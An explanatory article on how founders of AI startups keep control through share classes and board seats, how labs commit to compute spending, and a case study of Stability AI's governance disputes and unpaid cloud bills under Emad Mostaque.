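# Founder control at AI startups and the oversight of computing costs and research teams

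## How founders keep control and how AI labs pay for computing power

An AI startup is a young company that develops artificial intelligence models or sells products built on them. It typically raises money by selling shares to venture capital funds. A startup that trains its own models spends a large part of that money on compute, the computing power used to train and run them. A founder has control if they can decide the shareholder vote, the board vote or both, however much of the company they own. If a startup with such a founder spends heavily on compute, the founder may be able to commit it to years of payments that nobody else in the company can refuse.

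Founders of AI companies have recently been in a strong position to ask for control. A guide to AI financings on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, describes founders asking for ten votes per share, a board majority and vetoes over later financings. They often ask for these terms together, sometimes in the first institutional round. According to the guide, this shift is limited to a small part of the market, and investors elsewhere still get the customary protections. Investors compete hardest in that part of the market, so the companies with the weakest checks on spending may also raise money the fastest.

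### Shareholders, directors and the chief executive

American venture-backed companies usually incorporate in Delaware, so its law is the natural reference point. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board of directors manages the company or directs those who do. Shareholders elect the directors, can remove them, and vote on a short list of major acts such as mergers. The chief executive is an officer with whatever duties the bylaws or a board resolution assign. *The Delaware Way*, an official state guide, lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's decisions. For a cloud contract, this means that the chief executive signs, the board can insist on approving it first, and shareholders ordinarily have no vote.

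A Delaware court will not reopen a board's decision to sign a compute contract merely because the contract turned out badly, provided that most of the directors had no conflict of interest and the board took due care and acted in good faith.

A founder can control the shareholder vote without controlling the board. Founders and staff usually hold common stock, while investors hold preferred stock, which carries extra rights. NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, a model charter from the trade association of American venture investors, reserves some board seats for directors elected by preferred holders and some for directors elected by common holders, and leaves the rest to all shareholders voting together. If preferred holders elect two of five directors, common holders elect two and all shareholders elect one, a founder with most of the common votes and most of the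 votes overall fills three seats and controls the board. If preferred holders instead elect three, common holders one and all shareholders one, the founder fills only two. The three investor directors can then dismiss the founder as chief executive, and the founder cannot vote them off without cause, because only the class that elected them has that power.

A founder with a friendly majority on the board can still lose control without enough shares to keep those directors in place, because a majority of the shareholder votes can ordinarily remove directors with or without cause. If the company staggers its directors' terms, shareholders usually need cause. Delaware law also allows a company's charter to give one director more votes than the others. On a board of five, a founder with five votes can outvote the other four directors if they have one vote each. The extra votes also count in board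 committees unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise.

### The arithmetic of super-voting shares

Super-voting shares carry more votes than ordinary shares, often ten each. At SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, Class B shares carry ten votes each and Class A shares carry one. Reuters' *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) lists Alphabet, Meta and Palantir among the other companies with more than one class of shares. The Council of Institutional Investors, a group of large shareholders, has long fought this structure.

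Let a founder own a fraction *f* of all the shares, with *n* votes on each, while everyone else holds one-vote shares. The founder's votes are then in proportion to *n* × *f* and everyone else's to 1 − *f*. The founder has a majority when

*n* × *f* > 1 − *f*, which is the same as *f* > 1/(*n* + 1).

A founder whose shares carry ten votes each needs just over 1/11 of the equity, or about 9.1%, to outvote shareholders with one vote a share. In a company with 1,000 shares, for example, a founder with 91 ten-vote shares casts 910 votes against the other shareholders' 909. With 100 votes a share, the founder needs just over 1/101 of the equity, or about 1%.

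Fundraising slowly reduces this majority. A founder who owns 30% of a company casts 30% of the votes with ordinary shares, but 81% with ten-vote shares if all other shares carry one vote. If the company then doubles its share count by selling one-vote shares to investors, the founder owns 15% and casts 64%. After a second doubling, the founder owns 7.5%, casts 45% and no longer has a majority. With 100 votes a share, the founder would still cast 89% of the votes with that 7.5% stake.

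A founder's control depends largely on who else holds super-voting shares. If co-founders own another 10% of the company in ten-vote shares, a founder needs more than 17.3% to outvote everyone else combined. Founders who reliably vote together need only 9.1% between them.

### Vetoes, observers and the duty of oversight

Investors who cannot win a vote may still hold protective provisions, which let a class of shareholders veto listed decisions. The September 2023 version of the NVCA charter lists a sale or winding-up, changes to the charter, new shares that rank alongside or ahead of the investors' own, dividends and buybacks, borrowing above an agreed sum, and changes to the size of the board or to the votes of any director. The borrowing item covers debt securities and borrowed money, but no item covers an ordinary contract to buy services. A founder may therefore need the investors' consent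 to borrow $50 million but not to sign a $500 million cloud contract, unless the investors have negotiated a veto over such contracts in the charter or in a separate agreement.

How well a veto protects investors also depends on the remedy a court will grant when a company ignores it. The notes to the model charter cite a 2010 Delaware case in which a company issued promissory notes in breach of its preferred holders' consent right. The court let the promissory notes stand because cancelling them might have made the company insolvent, and it thought damages would compensate the investor. In response, the NVCA added optional wording that makes such an act void from the outset.

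Some investors get a board observer, who attends board meetings and receives the papers but has no vote. An observer who sees a problem coming can tell the investor but do little else about it. According to MoFo ScaleUp's *Common Provisions in Venture Capital Term Sheets*, a law firm's guide for startups, observers don't owe the company a director's duties, and the company may send them out of the room to protect legal advice or trade secrets. Stradley Ronon, another law firm, warns that little statute or case law governs observers, so their position depends on the contract.

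Directors' duty of oversight requires them to set up a way to learn about serious risks, monitor it and act on its warnings, as a second article on Mondaq explains. Delaware courts also hold officers to a duty of oversight.

Investors' information rights, observer seats and investor directors' approval rights typically end when the company lists on a stock exchange or is sold, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody. Super-voting shares can outlast the listing, as they did at Google and Facebook. A founder may therefore face fewer contractual checks after the company goes public, although stock-exchange rules and public disclosure requirements then apply.

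### Four ways to buy compute

On-demand rental is the most flexible arrangement. The lab pays a cloud provider only for the hours it uses and can stop the same day, but the machines are hard to get. Gerut (2026), in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*, reported in August that CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in AI chips, had almost nothing left to sell in the near term. In its first-quarter filing, CoreWeave (2026) attributed 98% of its revenue to customer commitments, so on-demand rental accounted for at most 2%.

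Flexible buyers also bear the risk of price changes. CoreWeave raised prices across its products by 25% in July 2026 and by another 10% later in the quarter, according to IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). The two increases compound to 37.5%. Rental prices for older chips also rose, by 30% to 50% in a single quarter, according to the company's account in Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026).

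Reserved capacity gives a lab a fixed number of machines for a fixed period. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, sells blocks of one to 64 servers for up to six months and takes payment upfront (AWS, 2026). Under the terms in AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, a lab can book up to eight weeks ahead and cannot cancel. In January 2026, AWS raised the hourly rate for one type of server from $34.608 to $39.799 (InfoQ, 2026). At the new rate, 64 servers for six months would cost about $11 million, and the lab would get no refund if its plans changed partway through.

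At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave's customers had signed multi-year contracts for $98.8 billion of computing that it had yet to deliver. CoreWeave expected to earn 36% of that within two years, 39% in the following two years, and the remaining 25% in years five to seven. CoreWeave (2026) put its backlog, a slightly broader measure, at $132.5 billion by the end of September.

The customer often has to pay under such a contract even if its researchers don't use the machines. According to CoreWeave's filing, customers may receive credits for inadequate service, late delivery, and committed capacity that CoreWeave has the right to resell. A lab can't claim credits just because it wants less compute, and CoreWeave has little reason to make an exception, because it raises part of its financing against customer contracts.

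The last option is to own the data centre, or at least the chips inside it. An owner can take on long leases and heavy debt. CoreWeave's accounts show data centre leases with initial terms of five to 15 years, about $47 billion of debt, and quarterly interest of $846 million against operating income of $207 million. An owner can sell chips or rent them out at the market price at the time. Switching them off saves electricity but does not reduce the debt.

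| Arrangement | What a manager can cut next month | What still binds the company |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand rental | Nearly all of it | Charges for hours already used |
| Reserved capacity | Future bookings | The current block, up to six months at AWS |
| Multi-year commitment | Little, unless the contract allows resale or reduction | The remaining payments, for as long as seven years at CoreWeave |
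| Owned data centre | Electricity and some running costs | Leases, loans and the price of the chips |

Labs tend to combine long-term compute commitments with on-demand rental, and the mix determines how fast they can cut spending. For example, a lab might spend $10 million a month on compute, $8 million of it under commitments and $2 million on demand. If it halved its research programme, it could drop all of the on-demand rental, but its bill would fall by only 20%.

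### From the budget to the bill

In an orderly company, a chain of controls runs from the board's budget down to each researcher's computing jobs on the cluster (the large group of linked AI chips that researchers share) and back up to the board. For example, the board of a hypothetical lab might approve $60 million of compute for the year, or $5 million a month.

According to MoFo ScaleUp, some investors require the board to approve a month-by-month budget before each financial year, and some lead investors require their own director's consent to it. Without a budget, nobody has a figure to judge a bill against, and the argument about spending begins when cash runs low.

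Signing limits cap how much each officer may commit the lab to spend. The head of research might sign for up to $100,000, the finance chief for $1 million and the chief executive for $5 million, with anything larger going to the board. The limits have to apply to a contract's total cost. A three-year lease on a cluster at $3 million a month fits within the monthly budget but commits the lab to spending $108 million. If the lab has no limits, or applies them to the monthly charge, one officer can commit more than the year's budget.

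Before a lab signs a contract for computing power, its finance staff should check the terms for minimum payments, price changes, delivery dates and any right to resell unused capacity, and confirm that the lab will have the cash. Without this review, the lab may find that it cannot cancel when it needs to.

Quotas limit how much of the cluster a person, team or project may use. Without quotas, the chips go to whoever asks first or has influence with the founder, and a careless experiment can take chips needed for the main training run. If the lab rents computing power without a spending limit, the experiment can also run up a large bill overnight.

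The lab then uses usage records to charge each job to a team. On the $3 million cluster, a team that uses 40% of the available hours is charged $1.2 million a month, and a team that uses 45% is charged $1.35 million. The manager who asked for the cluster is charged the remaining $450,000 for the 15% of hours when it sits idle. Without these records, every team has a reason to treat compute as free, and the lab cannot work out what any project cost. The records are even more necessary when capacity is prepaid. AWS bills for a reserved block in a single upfront charge and afterwards bills only for the operating system while the servers run, so a month's bill can look small while machines the lab has already paid for sit idle.

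Finally, the finance chief compares the bill with the budget every month and explains any gap to the board. Suppose that from January the invented lab spends $6 million a month instead of $5 million. A monthly comparison would reveal the overspend after the first $1 million. Outside investors may find out later, because early-stage companies commonly leave monthly statements out of their investors' rights. Quarterly statements typically arrive within 45 days of the quarter's end, and by mid-May the overspend would be about $4.5 million. The board may be no better informed than the investors. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports, so a wrong figure from the cluster can reach the board without making any director liable.

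All these controls restrain employees far better than they restrain a founder. A founder who controls the board can have it raise the budget and waive the signing limits, and a researcher who refuses to lift a quota for the chief executive risks losing their job.

### Three questions for any AI lab

A company's charter sets out who can overrule the founder through its share classes, board seats and vetoes. Whether anyone does so in practice also depends on whether the people with those powers learn of a problem in time and are willing to use them. Investors who hope to join the next financing round may be unwilling.

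The power to sign a contract for compute is separate from the power to decide who uses the machines. A finance chief may negotiate the contract for a cluster and then have no say in how it is used, while a research head may allocate the chips without ever seeing the bill.

AI research often relies on distributed teams, whose members work in different cities or countries, or for different employers. A university scientist may run experiments on a company's computing cluster without having a manager there. Someone still has to decide what that scientist may run, account for the cost, and step in when the work goes wrong.

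## Stability AI: investors who could not remove the founder

Stability AI is a London company best known for Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022. Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, co-founded the company in 2019 and ran it until he resigned in March 2024. In October 2023, one of the two firms that had led the company's main funding round demanded that he step down, but it had no power to remove him.

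The fullest account comes from Mathews and Garfinkle (2024), in *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder*. For Fortune magazine, they interviewed 20 investors, founders and former employees and read hundreds of pages of documents. Much of their account of events inside the company comes from unnamed sources. Court papers, company statements and UK corporate filings cover less but are better evidence of who held the votes.

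### A $1 billion valuation in about five weeks

About ten days after Stable Diffusion's first public test, Malachi Price of Coatue, a New York hedge fund that also backs startups, emailed Mostaque to introduce himself. Within another ten days, Mostaque told someone close to him that he had a term sheet, an investor's proposed terms. In September, Coatue agreed to invest $50 million at a valuation of $500 million, and Lightspeed Venture Partners, a Silicon Valley firm, then joined as co-lead. Smaller investors had valued the company at $100 million just weeks before the round closed. It closed on 19 September 2022, raising $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion.

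Two people familiar with the deal told Mathews and Garfinkle that the investors had more than a month to examine the company. They looked at revenue figures, spoke to customers, ran a background check on Mostaque and had their own data scientists reproduce the company's numbers. They also reviewed its compute contract with Amazon, so they knew about that commitment before investing. The company then used some of the new money to pay overdue cloud bills.

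In return, the investors got limited board representation. Sri Viswanath, a Coatue partner, became a director, and Gaurav Gupta of Lightspeed became a board observer. Investors can check whether a company's figures are right before a deal, but those checks give them no power to act if the founder later runs the company badly.

### Where the votes came from

Mostaque did not need super-voting shares because he owned most of the company. According to the *Complaint* (2023) in a lawsuit by his co-founder Cyrus Hodes, Mostaque took 70% of the shares when they set up the American company in October 2020. Hodes took 15%, and a third founder who had put in some working capital took the other 15%. Mostaque later bought all of Hodes's shares for $100, raising his stake to 85%.

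The 2022 round hardly changed this. At a $1 billion valuation, $101 million buys about 10% of a company. If Coatue's $50 million went in at the earlier $500 million valuation, the new investors' combined stake was closer to 15%. Mostaque would have kept between 73% and 76%, leaving aside any shares that staff and earlier investors held. UK filings listed his holding as 75% or more, according to Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Is No Longer Controlled by Former CEO Mostaque* (2024).

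The high valuation therefore meant that the investors paid more per share and had less influence. If they had invested the same $101 million at the $100 million valuation of a few weeks before, they would have owned about half of the company. Mostaque's stake would have fallen to about 42%, and he would have needed allies to win a shareholder vote.

Hodes disputes how Mostaque acquired the extra 15%. Hodes sold 800,000 shares for $80 in October 2021 and his last 200,000 for $20 in May 2022. He alleges in his complaint that Mostaque led him to believe the company was nearly worthless, told him it was turning to climate work, and hid the image generator and talks with investors from him. He argues that the purchase let Mostaque keep greater control once new investors came in. He also quotes emails from the summer of 2021 in which he complained that he could not see the money going in and out.

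Mostaque and the company dispute the allegations (Metz and Bergen, 2024, *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*). *Man says he cofounded Stability AI, tricked into selling out for $100* (Daily Journal, 2023) quotes a spokesperson calling the suit "without merit" and reports that an earlier, similar suit had been withdrawn. In October 2023, Stability AI asked the federal court in California to dismiss the case as "seller's remorse", according to Law360's *Hodes v. Mostaque et al*.

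Hodes's complaint says that Mostaque was already negotiating with venture capital firms at a $1 billion valuation in May 2022, which fits poorly with later reporting that Coatue first emailed in August. His narrower claim that some fundraising had begun has better support. He cites a public statement by Jim O'Shaughnessy, whose firm joined the round, that his own checks on the company started in April 2022. This evidence is relevant only to Hodes's smaller share sale, in May. For the 800,000 shares he sold in October 2021, Hodes relies mainly on the claim that Mostaque concealed the image generator.

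By 2024, Hodes was suing in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes. His claims there included fraud, negligent misrepresentation and breach of fiduciary duty, according to Lexis Legal News' *Cyrus Hodes v. Mohammad Amad Mostaque, et al*. In April 2024 the two sides were arguing about another motion to dismiss, as Mealey's reported in *Propriety Of $100 Stability AI Stock Sale At Issue In Delaware Briefing* (2024). Hodes said he had reasonably relied on statements that the company was worthless. The defendants replied that he had his own reasons for selling and now wanted a windfall. The outcome of the case is unclear.

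Even if Hodes had won completely, Mostaque would probably have stayed in control. Without the disputed 15%, he would still have held roughly 60% to 63% of the company after the 2022 round.

### One investor director among insiders

Coatue at first tried to help. Viswanath worked on hiring a vice-president of engineering and a head of personnel. His colleague David Cahn helped with daily operations and business strategy from late 2022 until he left Coatue at the end of January 2023. According to one unnamed person, Viswanath told the company that month that it should hire a new chief executive. Viswanath had one vote on the board, and Mostaque stayed for another 14 months.

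Former employees said the company depended heavily on its founder and had little structure around him. Dan Jeffries, an early adviser who was briefly an executive, said on the record that the only strategy the company ever carried out was Mostaque's. In December 2022, staff could not find Mostaque and had to deal with investors who wanted to speak to him. Mostaque told Mathews and Garfinkle that he takes a few days "off the grid" each quarter. He also said that a fixed business strategy would have been "weird" for such a company so early on, and he blamed a culture clash and some poor leadership hires he had made.

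Mostaque's wife, Zehra Qureshi, was a director and the head of communications. Some former employees found her difficult to work with, but one said that Stability AI would never have got started without her. She left the board shortly before June 2023, and Scott Trowbridge, an early employee, took her place. A former employee said the board had "absolutely" played a part in her departure, which Mostaque denies.

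In June 2023, Forbes alleged that Mostaque had exaggerated his credentials and the company's partnerships and capabilities. He denied the allegations in a blog post. One of the company's backers stressed to The Information, a technology news site, that it was only a minority investor without a board seat and did not know everything. That was a fair description, but the investor had accepted this position when it bought its shares.

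Documents that Mathews and Garfinkle reviewed show that Lightspeed had its own concerns, independent of press reports. The firm told Stability AI's leaders that it was surprised by the company's cash position and that some recent figures did not match earlier discussions. This is stronger evidence than the anonymous complaints about management. It also suggests that an observer seat was a poor way to follow the company's cash. Either the board papers gave an incomplete picture, or Lightspeed's observer did not see everything.

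Both firms left the boardroom that autumn. Coatue gave up its seat on 5 October 2023 because the chipmaker Intel was investing in Stability AI. *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* (Bergen and Metz, 2023) reports that Coatue had a large stake in Intel's rival AMD. Its departure was therefore not simply a protest. Gupta gave up his observer role after differences over the company's direction, according to Bloomberg.

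| Period | Directors identified by name | Coatue and Lightspeed |
|---|---|---|
| After the 2022 round | Mostaque, Qureshi, O'Shaughnessy, Viswanath | One director and one observer |
| From shortly before June 2023 | Trowbridge in place of Qureshi | One director and one observer |
| After both firms left in autumn 2023 | Mostaque, Peter O'Donoghue, Trowbridge, O'Shaughnessy | Nobody |

Three of the four remaining directors were company executives. The fourth, O'Shaughnessy, was an early investor who, according to Hodes's complaint, had become executive chair after the 2022 round.

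### The letter of 24 October 2023

Coatue wrote to the company's management 19 days after giving up its board seat, calling on Mostaque to step down and on the company to start negotiating a sale. Bergen and Metz first reported the letter for Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, and Fortune then confirmed it independently. According to Bloomberg's sources, Coatue argued that Mostaque's leadership had driven out several senior managers and left the company in a weak financial position.

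In the letter, Coatue also asked what the company had paid the insiders Mostaque, O'Donoghue, Trowbridge and Qureshi, and it wanted non-executive directors to approve future bonuses and payments. Mostaque answered that all related-party transactions, payments and bonuses "have always been board-approved".

His answer is partly convincing, because for about a year Coatue had its own director on the board, who could have objected to any payment the board considered. But three of the four people named in the letter were sitting directors, and the fourth had left the board only a few months earlier. Board approval is a weak safeguard when most of the directors are receiving the money. Coatue's remedy was also flawed, because by then the board had at most one non-executive member, O'Shaughnessy.

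A Stability AI spokesperson told Bloomberg that Mostaque's leadership had been "instrumental" to the company's success and that it was not trying to sell itself. But several unnamed people said it had approached possible buyers in the preceding weeks, including Jasper, which makes marketing software, and Cohere, a Canadian AI company that declined to talk. If they were right, management was already exploring the sale that Coatue wanted while refusing to replace the chief executive.

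Mostaque told Mathews and Garfinkle that Coatue could not unseat him because he controlled the board, held a majority of the voting power, and there was no mechanism for removing him. The UK filings support his claim about the shares. Two of the other three directors worked under him, and his majority would ordinarily have let him replace any director who turned against him. Protective provisions would not have let Coatue remove him either, because they give investors a veto over certain decisions, not the power to dismiss an executive.

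Coatue's other source of leverage was funding, but Mostaque had just raised money from Intel. In October 2023, Intel invested just under $50 million through a convertible note, a loan that can later turn into shares. Such notes usually carry no shareholder votes until they convert, so the company could raise cash without reducing the founder's majority.

Some investors thought Coatue was wrong. Joseph Jacks, who had also backed the company, called Mostaque "a visionary and the boss" and accused Coatue and Lightspeed of trying to force him out of his own company. Other supporters of Mostaque saw the letter as a betrayal and a power grab.

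### Why he left

Late on Friday 22 March 2024, Stability AI announced that Mostaque had resigned as chief executive and as a director "to pursue decentralized AI". The board appointed Shan Shan Wong, the chief operating officer, and Christian Laforte, the chief technology officer, as interim co-chief executives. O'Shaughnessy, the chairman, thanked Mostaque for his leadership.

Mostaque said the decision to resign was his own. In posts on X quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Emad Mostaque resigns as CEO of troubled generative AI startup Stability AI* (2024), he pointed out that he held the controlling shares and said he was stepping down because concentrated power in AI "is bad for us all". He told Fortune that he had been thinking for a month about leaving, that the job was hard, and that there were better chief executives than him "to scale a business".

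The filings support Mostaque's claim that no one could force him to resign. According to Bloomberg Law, he was still the controlling shareholder after he resigned. But this also weakens his public explanation that he left to spread power more widely, since he kept the controlling shares for seven months after giving up the job.

The company had also failed to raise another large funding round, which a majority shareholder cannot obtain by voting. Investors had asked Mostaque to seek one in early 2023, reportedly at a valuation of about $4 billion, and he met several firms without success. A former employee said Mostaque kept promising a data room, the set of confidential papers that prospective investors examine, but that it never appeared. Mostaque disputes that formal valuation talks took place. He says that existing and strategic investors who asked for the data room got access, and that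 others did not because no formal process had begun.

Coatue's letter probably made fundraising even harder. It had no legal force, but once Bloomberg reported it, prospective investors knew that a lead backer wanted the founder to leave. Mathews and Garfinkle concluded that the leak made it difficult for the company to progress.

Stability AI also had limited cash. When Intel invested, the company was spending about $8 million a month on bills and payroll, according to two unnamed people. In a post he later deleted, Mostaque wrote that revenue had been $1.2 million in August 2023 and was heading for $3 million in November. On those figures, Intel's money would have covered the shortfall for roughly seven to ten months, or until between May and August 2024. Unpaid cloud bills could have used up the money sooner, while a later investment from Supermicro, a server maker, would have given the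 company more time. The company was probably not about to run out of money when he resigned, but it needed a new investor soon.

Senior people had been leaving throughout. SiliconANGLE lists four vice-presidents who had left within a year, as well as the former chief researcher, David Ha. Days before Mostaque resigned, Forbes reported the departure of Robin Rombach, who had led the Stable Diffusion research team, and of his colleagues Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz. They left during the month in which Mostaque says he was considering leaving himself. Not everyone left because of Mostaque. Ed Newton-Rex, the head of audio, resigned over the company's position on copyright.

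Charles King, an industry analyst, told SiliconANGLE that Mostaque was most likely responding to pressure from investors or the board to sell the company to a larger one. King inferred this from the public remarks. No document shows that the board or an investor gave Mostaque an ultimatum in March 2024. The more cautious reading is that he chose to leave when staying had become very difficult, because backers were unwilling to fund the company under him and its best-known researchers had left.

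The investors' next step fits that reading. In June 2024, Coatue and Lightspeed both put money into a rescue round under a new chief executive, according to Sifted's *Lightspeed and Coatue back GenAI unicorn Stability AI in fresh funding round* (2024), so they were evidently still willing to back the company once somebody else was running it.

Mostaque's formal control of the UK company ended on 28 October 2024, when the American company Stability AI, Inc. replaced him as its registered controller, according to *Stability Ai Ltd*, Endole's copy of the official entries. The entry does not show whether he kept a smaller stake through the American company. Coatue returned to the board in 2026, represented by its co-founder Thomas Laffont, according to the company's announcement in AAP's *The Entertainment Industry's Biggest Names Back Stability AI in Latest Funding Round*.

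## Stability AI: cloud bills, shared computing power and remote researchers

Mostaque's shares protected him from his investors, but Stability AI still had to pay for computing power, its largest cost in 2023. The company let outside researchers use some of that computing power free of charge. When he resigned in March 2024, it owed large sums to its cloud providers.

### $11,300 an hour

The best evidence on the company's spending is an internal forecast from October 2023, which Forbes saw and reported the following March. The forecast put compute for the year at $99 million, wages and other operating expenses at $54 million, and sales at $11 million, according to Slashdot's *Stability AI Reportedly Ran Out of Cash To Pay Its Bills*, which reproduces an article from The Register, a technology site. Forbes also drew on more than 30 current and former employees, investors and industry experts,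 according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil*. Many outlets repeated Forbes's figures, so their reports are not independent confirmation.

The $99 million for compute averages about $11,300 an hour over a year. Compute made up 65% of the forecast costs, or $9 for every dollar of sales. Cutting staff could not have closed the gap, because the company would still have lost $88 million with no wages or other operating expenses. The forecast loss of $142 million was larger than the company's $101 million funding round of 2022.

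The forecast implies costs of almost $13 million a month, but a report from that autumn put spending on bills and payroll at roughly $8 million a month (Fortune, 2023). Both figures could be right if the lower one covers only cash paid out, because a company that skips its cloud bills pays less than it owes.

The figures for early 2024 are harder to reconcile. The Decoder reports a forecast for February of $5.4 million in revenue against $8 million in costs, which implies a loss of $2.6 million. Pixelsham's *The Maker of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI Is Collapsing, Considering Sale* relays The Information's figures for the first quarter, which show revenue of less than $5 million and a loss of more than $30 million. The February revenue forecast is higher than the revenue reported for the whole quarter, so either it was too hopeful or it counted deals that had not yet become revenue.

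### Bills the company did not pay

Stability AI had fallen behind on its AWS bills once before, and paid what it owed with money from its 2022 funding round. By then its operations and cloud services had cost more than $50 million, according to a Business Insider figure on Stability AI's website. A year later it was behind again, and the trade publication Data Center Dynamics lists the arrears that Forbes found in the October forecast and through its own other reporting.

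| Supplier | What Stability AI owed in October 2023 |
|---|---|
| AWS, July bill | $1 million |
| AWS, August bill | $7 million, which the company did not plan to pay at the end of October |
| AWS, September and October bills | Amount not reported |
| Google Cloud | $1 million |
| CoreWeave | $600,000 |

The known amounts add up to $9.6 million. If September and October each cost as much as August, the total was closer to $24 million. The company had less than $4 million in cash. It considered delaying tax payments to the UK government so it could pay its American staff, according to Slashdot.

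Mostaque had hoped to raise $95 million at the end of the year. Intel promised about $50 million, but only $20 million arrived. Even if Stability AI paid off none of its arrears, $20 million would have covered its monthly cash shortfall for only three or four months, while $50 million would have covered it for seven to ten. Intel also wanted Stability AI to be the main customer for a new supercomputer with 4,000 Intel chips, which would have made the startup's newest investor one of its suppliers too.

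The UK accounts support the reports that cash was short. CompTrack's *Stability AI Ltd*, a summary of official filings, shows that the UK company's bank balance fell from £30.44 million to £3.29 million (about $4.2 million) in the nine months to the end of December 2023. Its American parent may have held other cash, so this may not be the group's total.

The accounts are much less useful for checking the arrears. The UK company's total liabilities were about £85.5 million in March 2023, before the first missed AWS bill in the October forecast, and £55.87 million in December. Much of the December total was therefore probably something other than overdue cloud bills, such as money owed to the American parent.

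These accounts were also filed too late to serve as a warning. According to the Companies House register entry, *Company Overview for STABILITY AI LTD (12295325)*, the company has nine months after its year-end to file. On that timetable, the accounts to March 2023 were due by the end of December 2023. The company filed them on 11 September 2024, according to Endole. A supplier who checked the register in early 2024 would have found no accounts for any part of 2023.

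### A plan to rent out the chips

The company hoped to solve the problem by reselling computing power from its cluster. In its October report, it projected that this "managed service" would bring in $139 million in 2024, about 98% of its expected revenue. It expected roughly $3 million from everything else it sold, including access to its own models.

In 2022 Stability AI had more than 4,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running at AWS. Renting them all out around the clock for a year at $4 an hour each would have earned it about $140 million. On those numbers, its plan to rent out chips would have left none for its own researchers unless it leased more. It also looked into reselling a cluster, leased through CoreWeave, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

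Former staff were uneasy about the idea. One told Forbes that "there wasn't any management happening" in the managed service, and another said the company's internal position was that it was not reselling compute at all. It is unclear whether the AWS contract allowed resale. The plan suggests that by late 2023 the company had bought far more compute than it could afford to use and could not simply return it.

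### Who used the cluster

Mostaque often described the AWS cluster as one of the world's ten largest supercomputers. Stability AI's own researchers used it to build image, audio, video and 3D models, according to Forbes, as quoted by OSnews.

Outside groups also trained open models on compute that Stability AI paid for. They included EleutherAI, a research group that began as a volunteer community, and LAION, a German non-profit that publishes huge collections of captioned images. Slashdot reports that the company gave away "a sizable portion" of its cloud resources to any outsider who wanted to experiment with its models, but does not say how large that portion was or how people applied.

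The company's formal promises were narrower. When Stability AI chose AWS as its preferred cloud provider, Amazon (2022) announced that the two companies would make Stability AI's open-source tools and models available to students, researchers, startups and businesses. The announcement concerned finished software, which costs little to share, whereas computing time costs the company money for every hour that someone else uses the chips.

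One outside researcher estimated that a single project, since cancelled, had received at least $2.5 million of compute over four months. Mostaque said that training Stable Diffusion, the model that made the company famous, took about 150,000 chip-hours on A100s, with a market price of about $600,000, according to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*. By these figures, the outside project received about four times as much compute by value. At the same price of $4 per chip-hour, it would have used about 217 chips around the clock, or roughly 5% of the 2022 cluster.

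Even so, the project did not bankrupt the company. It cost 2.5% of the $99 million compute bill for 2023. The $2.5 million figure is also one person's estimate, and Stability AI may have paid less if that person used market prices. Spreading the full bill over 4,000 chips for a year gives about $2.83 per chip-hour, including storage and other suppliers' charges.

The reporting does not establish who approved the project, whether it had a quota, or what usage records the company kept, so it does not show that access was unsupervised. A manager may have approved the full amount because the research looked worthwhile, and the researcher's ability to estimate the cost suggests that somebody could count the hours used. But nobody has publicly explained who made the decision or why the company cancelled the project.

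Stability AI tried to control at least one part of its cloud bill. In early 2023 it began looking for cheaper data storage, according to *Faster, More Affordable AI Training in the Cloud*, a customer story from WEKA, the storage company it chose. According to the story, managers' orders to delete old data rarely worked as planned, and maintaining the files alone took tens of thousands of processor hours a month. Stability AI reportedly got 15 times more capacity for about 80% of the old cost. WEKA published the story to sell its product, and the story covers storage, not the far more expensive chips.

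### Researchers with different employers

Stability AI had an office in London, but Mathews and Garfinkle report that a sizeable part of its workforce was remote. One former employee told them that staff in London might work on a marketing strategy one day and on "something completely different" the next. That person thought remote work made the confusion worse, but the London staff had the same problem even though they worked in the same building as their managers.

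Many of the researchers seem to have had a different legal employer from their London colleagues. The UK company had 45 employees in the period to December 2023. A few months later, the whole business had between 70 and 90 AI researchers and engineers, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI reportedly runs out of money and in negotiations to sell*. Unless the UK company hired very quickly during a cash crisis, at least 25 of them must have worked for the American parent, for another company or as contractors.

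People working for several employers developed Stable Diffusion. In a written statement to the US Congress, Stability AI (2023) said it had "collaborated with research partners" to release the model. A research group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich developed the underlying method with the video startup Runway, and the training images came from LAION's collections. Several of the Munich researchers, including Robin Rombach, later joined Stability AI.

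This arrangement caused arguments over credit. Mostaque angered other AI startups in 2022 by how he described his company's role in developing a prominent image model, according to The Information. When a company pays for the chips, a university employs the scientists and a non-profit supplies the data, each can fairly claim some of the credit.

Stability AI could instruct its own employees, but its power over outside researchers came mainly from its ability to withdraw their access to the cluster. It is unclear who employed the EleutherAI and LAION members who used the chips, or whether any of them had a manager at Stability AI. Some may have worked for the company while contributing to a volunteer project, which would make it even harder to tell staff from outsiders.

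Mostaque accepted part of the blame, admitting mistakes in managing the team and its processes. He said that the company did not focus on revenue until late 2023. "We made a company that could do hard things, but not easy things," he wrote. His critics and former staff would probably agree, since the company had trouble with a task as basic as paying its July cloud bill.

Rombach and two other members of the core Stable Diffusion team had left by March 2024, shortly before Mostaque did. Their departure hurt the company's chances of a sale. The Decoder suggested that a buyer would mainly want the research staff, some technical approaches and the Stable Diffusion brand. The earlier image models were already free to download, so nobody needed to buy the company to get them.

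### What the company got from being open

Stability AI (2023) told Congress that open releases let developers use and adapt a model freely and build new applications on it. Stability AI (2024) reported that people had downloaded Stable Diffusion more than 150 million times by June 2024. This self-reported figure may include repeat downloads by the same person, but it leaves little doubt that the model was popular. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that the company's models powered about 80% of AI-generated images online in 2024, though that share would be hard to measure reliably.

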